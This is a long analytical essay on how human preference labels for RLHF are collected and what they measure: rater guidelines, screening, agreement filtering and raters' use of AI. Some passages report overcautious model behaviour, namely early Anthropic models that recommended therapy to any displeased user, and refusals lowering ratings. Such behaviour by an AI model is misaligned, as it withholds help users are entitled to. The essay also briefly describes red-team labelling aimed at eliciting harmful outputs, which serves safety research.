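About 80% of the prompts in the reward model's training data came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. Raters were instructed to infer the user's intent and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user meant. When it did, the label recorded neither the rater's own preference nor the user's.

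Early in the project, raters had to say whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a response denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. For most of these, raters had to judge only whether the text itself had a certain feature.

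The instructions for the training labels ranked helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, while those for the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since "this is what we really care about". Changing the order in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which the researchers left to later work.

Suppose a user asks for a diet to lose ten kilograms in two weeks. Response A gives a day-by-day near-starvation plan. Response B explains why losing weight that fast is dangerous and offers a slower plan. A rater who puts helpfulness first should probably choose A, because it does what the user asked. The same rater should choose B under the evaluation rules, because A is more harmful and the request concerns health. The rater's choice can change even if their opinion of crash diets stays the same.

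Telling raters to reorder their priorities is some of the best evidence in the published guidelines that developers wanted guideline judgments, because the instruction would make little sense if the aim was to find out what raters' own priorities were. How many labels the change would reverse depends on how often the criteria conflict. Contractors marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as involving sensitive content, so helpfulness and harmlessness may have conflicted fairly rarely. But helpfulness and truthfulness could conflict on almost any subject, for instance when a confident answer is easier to use than an accurate one.

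The reversal also affects how to read the results, because InstructGPT learned from labels that put helpfulness first, while the raters who then "preferred" it to GPT-3 applied the opposite order. Ouyang and colleagues also revised the instructions during the project as they worked out what they wanted to measure, so the training data presumably contains judgments made under several versions of the guideline.

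### Anthropic's open terms and reversed labels

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave raters much more freedom. They didn't want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they mostly let raters decide. They hoped that a large, varied set of labels would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

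In Anthropic's helpfulness task, raters were also the users. They wrote a message to the model, received two responses, chose the "more helpful and honest" one and continued the conversation from it. These labels are more plausibly first-person preferences than InstructGPT's, because the raters had made the requests themselves and had to carry on with the response they chose. This interpretation is less plausible where raters made requests only for the sake of the job. In a message to selected raters, Anthropic suggested things to try, such as pasting in an encyclopedia article and asking for a summary.

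Anthropic did give raters some guidance on the helpfulness task. It linked to a page of more detailed instructions, which said that the model should help in the way a friend or an expert would. In one of the worked examples, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. One response recommends a web page that the model couldn't have looked up, another gives a made-up statistic about pet owners, and a third passes on advice from the model's son Cody, who is supposedly good with animals. Anthropic criticized all three for making things up, so raters were supposed to mark down such responses even if they liked them.

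The detailed page included instructions to check specific claims and treat web links with great suspicion, yet Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking. A guideline is evidence of what the developer wanted raters to judge, but raters can depart from it in practice.

Anthropic collected its harmlessness data through red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Raters tried to get the model to help with something like a bank robbery or to use toxic language, and at each turn they chose the more harmful of two responses. To train a harmless model on these labels, a developer has to treat the response the rater picked as the worse one.

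There were about 44,000 such comparisons, and interpreting them requires knowing what question the raters were asked. Someone who treated the choices as the raters' own preferences would wrongly conclude that the raters wanted to rob banks.

When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model mainly on helpfulness data, it did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness labels, and the reverse was also true. This must be partly because doing what the user asks makes a response more helpful when the request is innocent and more harmful when it isn't. Reward models trained on both sets of labels learned to favor helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones.

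Asking raters to choose the worse response also tended to make conversations get worse, because each conversation continued from the chosen response. The data therefore contained few examples of a model handling a harmful request well over several turns, and the model learned from the labels what to avoid but very little about what to do instead. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained models recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers had to train on a larger share of helpfulness prompts to counter this, and they advised others to have raters choose the better response.

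In early trials, some raters got confused when they had to provoke harmful behavior and then pick the least harmful response, and they often made mistakes. The labels from those mistakes reflect neither what the raters wanted nor what they thought of the responses.

### The instructions compared

The later instructions are generally longer, but length doesn't reliably show how much freedom a rater had. InstructGPT's instructions left more to the rater's judgment than the few lines on happy continuations, despite being much longer, because its raters had to weigh several criteria across almost any kind of request.

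| Dataset | Question asked | Criteria | Room left to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari games (2017) | In which clip do better things happen? | A goal for each robot or game, sometimes with a tiebreaker | Little, mainly how to credit partial progress |
| Story continuations (2019) | Which of four continuations is happiest, or most vividly descriptive? | Mood, with a rule against explicit or offensive text; or physical detail | How to compare moods or descriptions |
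| Short summaries (2019) | Which of four summaries is best? | Useful, accurate, clear on its own, nothing added | How to weigh different faults, and whether copying is one |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Which of two summaries is better, and how sure are you? | Six qualities in rough order of importance | The exact weights, subject to the researchers' feedback |
| Book summaries (2021) | Which summary is better for its length? | Coverage, accuracy and coherence, plus abstraction | How much abstraction matters |
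| InstructGPT, training (2022) | How do these responses rank? | Helpfulness first, then truthfulness and harmlessness | What the user intended |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation (2022) | How do these responses rank? | Truthfulness and harmlessness usually first | What the user intended, what counts as "much" or "slightly", and a first-person question in borderline cases |
| Anthropic, helpfulness (2022) | Which response is more helpful and honest? | Loosely defined, with examples of falsehoods to reject | Most of what "helpful" means |
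| Anthropic, red teaming (2022) | Which response is more harmful? | Loosely defined | Most of what "harmful" means |

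## Asking raters for their own view or for a verdict under a standard

Most of the instructions from 2017 to 2022 asked for a verdict, but a developer can ask about the same two responses in other ways and get a different answer. Suppose a woman pastes in her father's biopsy report and asks what it means. Earlier in the conversation she mentioned that she is a nurse and can't stand doctors who talk around things. Response A explains the report and gives the five-year survival rate. Response B explains it without figures and suggests questions for the oncologist. The developer's policy is to give survival figures only when a user asks for them. One rater might answer four questions about this pair as follows:

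- **Which do you prefer?** A, because the rater would want to know the number.
- **Which would most people prefer?** B, because the rater suspects that most families would rather hear the number from a doctor.
- **Which better follows the policy?** B, since the woman didn't ask about survival.
- **Which would this user want?** Probably A, given what she said about doctors.

A dataset that recorded only the winners would contain two votes for each response, even though the rater hasn't changed their mind. Only the answer to "Which do you prefer?" is a first-person preference. The answer about the policy is a guideline judgment. The answers about most people and about this user are predictions that a survey or a conversation with the woman could prove wrong. A rater who answers for most people comes close to reporting a norm, though people often prefer things they consider improper. Some questions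 mix these types, such as InstructGPT's tie-breaker about what the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant.

### Personal opinions and written criteria

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset creators should decide in advance whether they want raters' own views. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to give their own views, so the data works like a very detailed survey. Prescriptive annotation discourages this and has raters apply one belief, spelled out in the guideline. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

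To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in the UK to three groups of 20. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but the groups received different questions and amounts of guidance. Fleiss' kappa in the table measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Guidance | Question | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
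|---|---|---|---|
| None, and raters should ignore what others might think | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A one-sentence definition | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines made a large difference, while the wording of the question apparently made very little. Raters told to apply "the criteria" but given only a one-sentence definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. That seems the most likely explanation, although 20 people interpreting a vague definition differently could produce similar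 numbers.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose only posts that had split an earlier set of raters two to one. They also put equal numbers of men and women in each group because they expected this to increase disagreement. But the result should worry a developer who asks which response is "more helpful" and assumes that the answers reflect a shared standard. Anthropic's loosely defined terms were closer to the one-sentence definition than to the detailed guidelines, so its raters may have answered a question about a standard with their personal opinions.

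The choice of approach also affects how to interpret disagreement. If two raters apply the same guideline and disagree, one of them has made a mistake or the guideline has a gap, and the developer should find out which. Disagreement between raters giving their own views may be what the researcher hoped to record. If nobody chose between the two approaches, nobody can tell which kind of disagreement the data contains. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse and found two that fitted neither approach. One had 11 detailed criteria, but one criterion was whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag, which leaves each rater to decide what counts as a problem.

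What else is on the screen can change the standard raters apply to the same question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then compared short stretches of a vehicle's route. Everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" One group also saw how many points the vehicle scored in each stretch, another saw how far its driving fell short of the best possible, and a third saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but people's choices shifted significantly toward whichever measure they saw.

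For later experiments, the researchers changed the question to "Which path do you prefer?" The vehicle's objective was still to maximize its score, and presumably nobody had a personal interest in where it drove. So the word "prefer" in a question is poor evidence that the answers are preferences.

### From recorded rules to verdicts

Even with a detailed guideline, a label doesn't show whether the rater used it. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose guideline-centered annotation, in which raters record which rules apply to an item and never see the labels. Researchers then use a table to convert the rules into labels. In the paper's example, a rater marks the sentence "Women are evil" with the rule it matches, and the table maps that rule to a label such as "sexist". If the researchers later want different categories, they can change the table without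 having the data annotated again.

In a test of this approach, four people sorted 200 sentences from news articles into subjective and objective using 12 rules. Two labeled the sentences in the usual way, and two recorded which rules applied. The pair recording rules agreed somewhat less on the final labels (0.46 and 0.58 on two batches, against 0.54 and 0.62 for the other pair, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less on which rules applied (0.29 and 0.39), but in most of those disagreements they still ended up with the same label. Recording rules also took about two and a half times as long.

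The pair working in the usual way reported that, as the study went on, they relied more on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. As Ruggeri and colleagues point out, these raters may have learned the rules by heart. Four people are too few for a general claim, but the study illustrates how matching labels can hide different reasons. If the raters of the retirement toast had been required to name a rule, the one who enjoyed the fax machine joke could have cited the ban on jokes about age, and the one clicking on the right-hand response would have had to find a rule to cite. But the rater who finds office jokes tiresome could have cited the same ban, so a recorded rule doesn't prove that the rule was the reason.

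Guideline-centered annotation assumes that once raters have established which rules apply, the verdict follows automatically. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested a closely related assumption and found that it fails. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs and a code of conduct for an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 crowdworkers judged each item under each of two conditions:

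- **Factual:** Workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. If a worker said yes to any of them, the researchers counted a violation.
- **Normative:** Workers read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

The two procedures gave different results, although logically they should agree. The share of workers finding a violation differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. The factual questions usually produced more violations. For 11 of the 12 features, workers who knew they were judging a violation were also less likely to report the feature itself. The gap was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals, and for 63% of the meals on which workers in the factual condition had disagreed most.

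Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The gap remained when they told workers in the factual condition what the judgment was about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. It also didn't seem to matter whether workers gave their verdict before or after their reasons, or whether they were asked about violating the rule or complying with it. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong verdict could harm someone, unlike a wrong description of a dog's size.

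Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts than models trained on normative labels, and they found violations too often. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the labels or throwing away 50 to 95% of the data. On forum comments, switching a small model to normative labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on factual labels improved accuracy by 2.1%.

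Balagopalan and colleagues count both of Röttger's approaches as "descriptive", because a rater who decides whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech hasn't yet said that it breaks a rule. In RLHF, a rater applying a guideline may likewise be judging either whether a response has a certain feature or whether it deserves to be marked down. When OpenAI replaced a general question about harm with narrower ones, it moved from asking for verdicts toward asking about features. A developer who treated every "yes" to a question about features as a violation would probably get a model stricter than the raters.

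There are two reasons to expect a smaller gap for chatbots. Raters have less cause to be lenient when marking down a response than when their judgment could lead to someone losing a job or a dog. And if raters are equally lenient toward both responses in a comparison, their leniency cancels out. But it would not always cancel out, because the gap in the experiments was widest for contentious items, and a comparison often pairs a borderline response with a clearly acceptable one.

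### People rating their own conversations

The simplest way to collect first-person views is to have people judge answers to their own questions. PRISM, the source of the comparison about South Africa's president, was collected this way. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something that mattered to the participant or reflected their values, and two had to be about something that people around them disagreed on.

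Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, but this was hidden so that participants wouldn't try to match earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. Participants were given no guideline on what makes a response good. The full dataset has 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

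Some of the results differ from what a guideline would produce. Refusals such as "Sorry I cannot engage" lowered a response's score, and statements that an AI has no personal opinions lowered it less. A developer might well want both on controversial topics, in which case raters following its guideline would reward them. Participants' preferences also differed even when they asked essentially the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists.

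First-person answers also depend on the question. Before the conversations, participants said how important qualities such as factual accuracy or creativity were to them in a language model. After each conversation, they said how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing their favorite response. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations, the models or the task design may explain this. People may also not know in advance what they will like.

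PRISM comes much closer to recording what users want than ratings by outsiders do, but it doesn't match it exactly. Participants earned £9 an hour, and many talked about abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict because the task called for something controversial. The top of the rating scale, "perfect", is also ambiguous, since a participant who gives that rating to an answer about abortion may mean that they liked reading it or that a chatbot ought to answer everyone that way.

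*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants a less ambiguous question: which of two answers would they prefer to receive? When the researchers repeated 75 of the comparisons in another session, participants chose the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Asking people for their own preference can't ensure that they have a settled one.

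### Answering for someone else

Most paid raters judge responses to other people's requests, so a developer who wants to know what users prefer relies on raters to take the user's point of view. Taking a particular user's point of view can greatly change the judgments, at least for AI judges. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", or informally trying out models on one's own tasks. They wrote profiles of four imaginary users and had AI judges compare answers to programming problems from each user's perspective. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, in 91% of comparisons when the user was an advanced developer and in 3% when the user was a beginner. GPT-5.1 often gave concise solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like answers.

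In another experiment, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had a language model choose which of two startup business models was more likely to succeed, changing only the role in the question. The model's answers differed by 16 percentage points between an investor's viewpoint and a founder's, and by 85 points between a founder's and an environmental activist's. The role changed the answers to a nominally factual question, even though which business will succeed doesn't depend on who is asking. Language models may exaggerate a role more than people would, and neither result shows that the judge represented the role accurately.

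Itzhak and colleagues also had six graduate students compare pairs of programming answers on behalf of a novice or an advanced developer. They told the students to ignore correctness and choose the answer that served that user better. When the answers were to standard benchmark problems, two students agreed on the overall winner 94.4% of the time on average. When the researchers had rewritten the problems to include the user's own circumstances and requirements, agreement fell to 40.0%, which was no better than chance.

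Students described the work as exhausting. Several admitted to skimming the longer responses, and some struggled to tell whether an answer met a technical preference that they didn't share or fully understand. So, perhaps surprisingly, requests with more information about the user were harder for outsiders to judge.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Only eight of the 32 pairs came from rewritten problems, and Itzhak and colleagues call those results noisy and inconclusive. The rewritten problems also led to longer answers, so fatigue may explain much of the drop. Because the users were imaginary, the study could measure only whether the students agreed with one another, not whether they correctly judged what a user wanted.

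*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outside raters' emotion labels with the writers' own. In the study, 123 social media users submitted 729 of their posts and marked the emotions they had expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people then labeled the same posts. Their score combined how many of the writer's emotions they found with how many of their guesses were right, with 1 being perfect. Raters of the writer's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, while raters who differed from the writer on at least two of these averaged 0.28. Language models scored 0.40.

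Emotions aren't preferences, and picking from 28 categories is harder than choosing between two responses. But the language models saw the same posts and instructions as the human raters, so the posts must have contained clues that the raters missed. More careful raters could presumably close some of the gap. The models' score was still low, which suggests that much of what the writers meant couldn't be recovered from their posts.

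Outsiders may also judge something other than what they were asked to judge. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had people read transcripts of conversations between users and systems that recommend products or films, and rate qualities such as the user's satisfaction and trust. Many of the separate ratings reflected a single impression of overall quality. A rater asked to estimate whether the user trusted the system may instead be reporting whether the conversation seemed good.

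A careful third party can often work out what someone else wants, as librarians do every day. In a survey by Itzhak and colleagues of 51 mostly technical people, 92% said they judged a model's output by whether it was correct, which a third party can check as well as the user can. Only 41% mentioned how well the output fitted their way of working, which a third party usually can't see. A third-party rater should therefore do well when nearly everyone making a request would want the same thing, or when the user has said what they want and the rater knows enough to recognize it.

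Familiarity with the user's point of view also helps, but it is easy to overestimate. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) asked Americans how offensive they found comments and how offensive members of another political group would find them. Independents predicted Republicans' reactions better than Democrats did. Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting others' reactions than when giving their own, perhaps because they shared a stereotype of the other side. High agreement among outside raters is therefore weak evidence that they understand the user.

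A developer can avoid the guesswork by asking users directly, for instance with a thumbs-up button, but it then learns only about the users who respond. Otherwise, raters have to rely on what the conversation reveals about the user. In the biopsy example, the rater could answer for the woman only because she had mentioned her job and her impatience with evasive doctors. Without those details, the rater would have to go by what most people want or by his or her own preferences.

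## How raters are selected and checked

Most developers that have described how they select raters favor people who already judge much as their own researchers do. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what companies have published about collecting feedback, found detailed accounts of hiring and training raters only for early projects such as InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Meta's Llama 2. It found very little about later models from the same companies, so more recent evidence comes mainly from open datasets.

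### Screening

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested candidate raters for InstructGPT in four ways. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. The researchers asked this last question because they wanted a team that could recognize offensive content on many subjects but couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group. They used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the writing, but made the final choice subjectively.

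*Llama 2* (2023) describes a stricter process. Candidates first took a timed test of grammar, reading and writing. They then took a test on sensitive topics and ranking, in which 80% of their answers had to agree with Meta's criteria. In another test, they had to match the preferences of Meta team members on more than 26 questions. *Decoding Alignment* notes that these tests may have applied only to people who wrote responses, not to those who compared them.

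Someone who fails a reading test will probably be worse at the job, but failing to match the preferences of Meta's staff may only mean that a rater has different preferences. Testing for a match makes sense if raters are standing in for the designers, as in Coyne's extension model.

To choose its 2022 raters, Anthropic looked at the roughly 20 people who were supplying about 80% of the data and kept working with those whose conversations were the most varied and sophisticated. It guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and it didn't filter raters by how often they agreed with its researchers.

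### Onboarding and the chat room

Stiennon and colleagues paid new raters to label a shared set of summaries and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters with one another. Raters could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room, and talk through disagreements with the researchers on video calls.

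Researchers' answers to raters' questions and discussions of hard cases add to the guideline without changing the document. If a rater asks whether a summary may leave out the poster's age and a researcher says yes, everyone who reads the reply has a new rule, but the labels from the week before were made without it. Raters who discuss hard cases are also no longer judging independently, so some of their later agreement comes from the discussion.

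Discussion can greatly increase agreement. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Someone may have pointed out a mistake, or one researcher may have persuaded another, and the final label would look the same in both cases.

The companies that supply raters may influence the labels too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. Raters from Scale AI mostly called one response clearly better, while raters from Translated, another vendor, more often called it slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. But Translated's raters had different prompts, which may have been easier, so the responses they compared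 may have been closer in quality.

### Gold labels

Developers also check raters during the work by mixing in questions they already have answers to. For the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues on stories and summaries, Scale AI taught the task to a few trusted raters and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into freelancers' work and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. Ziegler and colleagues also supplied a few gold labels of their own.

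Items that several people agree on tend to be clear, so this kind of check mostly catches raters who are careless or have misunderstood the task. It has little effect on the range of opinion about difficult items. It also failed to catch the raters who apparently judged summaries by looking for copied sentences. Ziegler and colleagues partly blame the speed of the process, since a bad rater's labels might have been used in training before anyone noticed. The gold items also became easier to recognize over time, because the original model had generated them and newer responses no longer resembled its output.

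### The early agreement figures

Comparing agreement rates between projects requires allowing for chance. Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four responses, so two people guessing would agree 25% of the time, compared with 50% if there were only two responses. The last column of the table rescales each agreement rate so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. For InstructGPT, it assumes a chance level of 50%, although raters could also mark ties.

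| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance | Distance from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations (2019) | Raters with each other | 38% | 25% | 17 |
| | Researchers with raters | 44% | 25% | 25 |
| | Researchers with each other | 62% | 25% | 49 |
| Reddit summaries (2019) | Raters with each other | 46% | 25% | 28 |
| | Researchers with raters | 38% | 25% | 17 |
| | Researchers with each other | 61% | 25% | 48 |
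| Reddit summaries (2020) | Raters with each other | 72% | 50% | 44 |
| | Researchers with raters | 73% | 50% | 46 |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% | 50% | 46 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% | 50% | 45 |
| | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% | 50% | 55 |
| Anthropic (2022) | Researchers with raters | about 63% | 50% | 26 |

The 2019 figures come from the paper's appendix, which contradicts the main text's report of 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters. On the 2019 Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers, but the samples were small enough that this could be chance. It is also what you would expect if many raters were rewarding copied sentences.

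A year later, with training and regular feedback, raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves. Raters matched the researchers 77% of the time on the subset of comparisons that the researchers labeled most, but across the training data, more than a quarter of the labels probably differed from what a researcher would have chosen. Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the comparisons being difficult and subjective.

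Taking the most common answer from three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every mismatch had been an independent error, agreement would have risen to about 81%. So raters probably shared some mismatches, either because they saw a summary differently from the researchers or because a researcher had made a mistake.

Surprisingly, the InstructGPT raters who skipped the screening test agreed with each other more often than those who passed it. Screening evidently wasn't necessary for raters to agree with each other, but the unscreened raters might have agreed less with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues don't report that rate of agreement. They also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the screened raters at a time. The models predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining raters' choices 69.6% of the time, so most of what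 they learned was common to the whole group.

### How a cutoff can remove an opinion

Suppose a developer tests candidates on 20 pairs of responses. Twelve have a clear answer, for example because one response names the wrong president. The other eight depend on whether friendly teasing improves a reply, which the guideline doesn't mention. The researchers happen to like teasing. All candidates match the researchers on 95% of the clear pairs. On the contested pairs, candidates who like teasing match them 80% of the time, and candidates who dislike it match them 30% of the time. Their expected scores are:

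- **Candidates who like teasing:** (12 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.80) / 20 = 89%
- **Candidates who dislike teasing:** (12 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.30) / 20 = 69%

With a cutoff of 75%, about 99% of the candidates who like teasing would pass, compared with 31% of those who dislike it (assuming each answer is independent). If equal numbers of each applied, people who dislike teasing would make up half of the candidates but only about a quarter of the raters. Agreement with the researchers on contested pairs would rise from 55% to 68%. The rejected candidates made no more mistakes on the clear pairs than those hired, though the developer might take the higher agreement as a sign of better quality.

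The same cutoff can let careless candidates through. A candidate who likes teasing but answers three in ten pairs at random would average 77%, well ahead of a careful candidate who dislikes teasing.

Eight contested pairs out of 20 is a plausible share. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, though some of that divergence must come from carelessness. The effect on InstructGPT was probably smaller than in this example, because OpenAI's cutoffs were soft and opinions are rarely so neatly divided.

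The risk is greatest when a test consists mostly of contested items. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, required its annotators to have "no obvious value biases" and to reach a kappa above 0.75 against a gold standard on 50 samples. They then practiced until their answers were consistent enough. This is reasonable if annotators only have to identify which value an option expresses. If they had to judge which value should take priority, the procedure would teach them to agree with the opinions in the gold standard. D2VBench is used to test models, not to train them, but a developer could screen raters for training data in the same way.

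### Removing raters, labels and whole items

Later projects also remove disagreement after collecting it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement among raters of this Nvidia dataset was low at first. Scale AI then removed the work of raters whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others, and Nvidia kept only the three labels closest to one another out of up to five for each response. Agreement on helpfulness reached a kappa of 0.706.

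Wang and colleagues used a similar rule for Nvidia's next dataset. Raters scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If five raters answer −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the rule keeps −2, −2 and −1, averages them and rounds to −2, so the training label marks the first response as better. The label doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred the second response, one of them strongly.

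Nvidia dropped the pair if even the three closest labels were more than two points apart. Wang and colleagues explain that in such cases the task was probably "overly subjective" or the raters had missed something important. The rule therefore removes real differences of opinion along with mistakes. They acknowledge that their final kappa of 0.890 partly reflects this filtering, so it doesn't show that raters agreed that closely to begin with. *Omni-Reward* (2025) likewise discarded 15% of its samples because its annotators, a small group of PhD students, couldn't reach a consensus.

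More agreement among raters doesn't necessarily make a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the raters who agreed least with the others, and it didn't help. Labels that raters were unsure about were also worth keeping. But the raters in this study had already passed a test and received regular feedback, and the researchers had fired the worst performers. Removing people who click at random is probably worthwhile, but competent raters who disagree most with the others may still provide useful information.

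### Telling error from dissent

The best argument for all these checks is that they remove carelessness and misreading. This is convincing where the guideline or the facts settle the answer. A rater who doesn't notice that a summary names the wrong person has made a mistake rather than expressed a minority view. The copied summaries of 2019 also show what can happen when checks are weak. And a developer that wants guideline judgments is entitled to say what its guideline means. The argument is much weaker on questions the guideline leaves open, because raters who agree with the researchers may only share their tastes.

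To find out which kind of disagreement it has, a developer could most simply score clear and contested items separately, and dismiss raters only for mistakes on the clear ones. It could also look for patterns in the mismatches. Someone guessing between two responses will match the researchers about half the time, whereas the candidates who dislike teasing chose the opposite response 70% of the time. The developer could also check whether raters give the same answer twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose using inconsistency as a warning sign.

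Asking raters for their reasons is slower but more direct. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) reports that in POLLUX, a project to evaluate Russian-language models, a supervisor read an annotator's comments before deciding how serious a mismatch with the reference answer was. A rater who withdraws an answer after seeing the relevant rule had made a mistake, but one who understands the rule and still disagrees either has a different view or has found a gap in the guideline.

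How raters read can also help in checking their work. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, which fits the idea that care produces agreement. But those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed more often, presumably because they were torn. Filtering them out as careless would remove some of the more attentive raters.

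Outsiders can rarely make these checks, because public datasets usually contain only the prompt, the responses and the label, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out.

### Raters who use AI

Some raters may now be passing on a chatbot's judgment. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, including 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses, most commonly because of an AI-like writing style or unusually fast work. Seventeen of the 44 blocked the workers, and 13 took no action. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

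These figures are for written answers, and the rate may differ for comparisons. AI use would be harder to detect in comparisons, because a click has no writing style. Nvidia's raters had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, which at least gives a reviewer some text to examine. Wang and colleagues let the raters search the web but prohibited AI tools, and both vendors took steps to prevent the use of these tools.

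Raters who make their own judgments may still be swayed by a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Those who saw a language model's suggested labels were no faster, but they were more confident. They often adopted the suggestions, so their labels as a whole moved closer to the model's.

Checking for agreement won't necessarily reveal that raters are consulting a chatbot. Two raters who use the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other, and if its choices resemble the researchers', both will score well on the screening test. A developer that relies on agreement could keep them and dismiss a careful rater who disagrees.

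## Ratings with no stable preference or standard behind them

A rater can pass every check, read both responses carefully and still have no preference between them. Suppose two retirement toasts are equally warm, but one compares the retiree to an oak and the other to a lighthouse. The guideline mentions neither comparison, and few people care which is used. The rater still has to choose one, and the resulting label looks the same as one based on a real preference or a guideline.

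### Missing opinions, improvised ones and different readings

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) compared what the same Americans said about public policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, a person's answer in one interview barely predicted their answer in the next. Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and the rest were answering more or less at random, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. He later called these random answers non-attitudes.

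If Converse was right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second answer should not help predict their third. This was almost exactly true for a question about power and housing. But weak opinions would produce the same pattern, because when someone has said yes once and no once, the order of the answers doesn't show which way they lean. An early reply, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had real attitudes, partly because a person's answers can vary over time even when they have an attitude.

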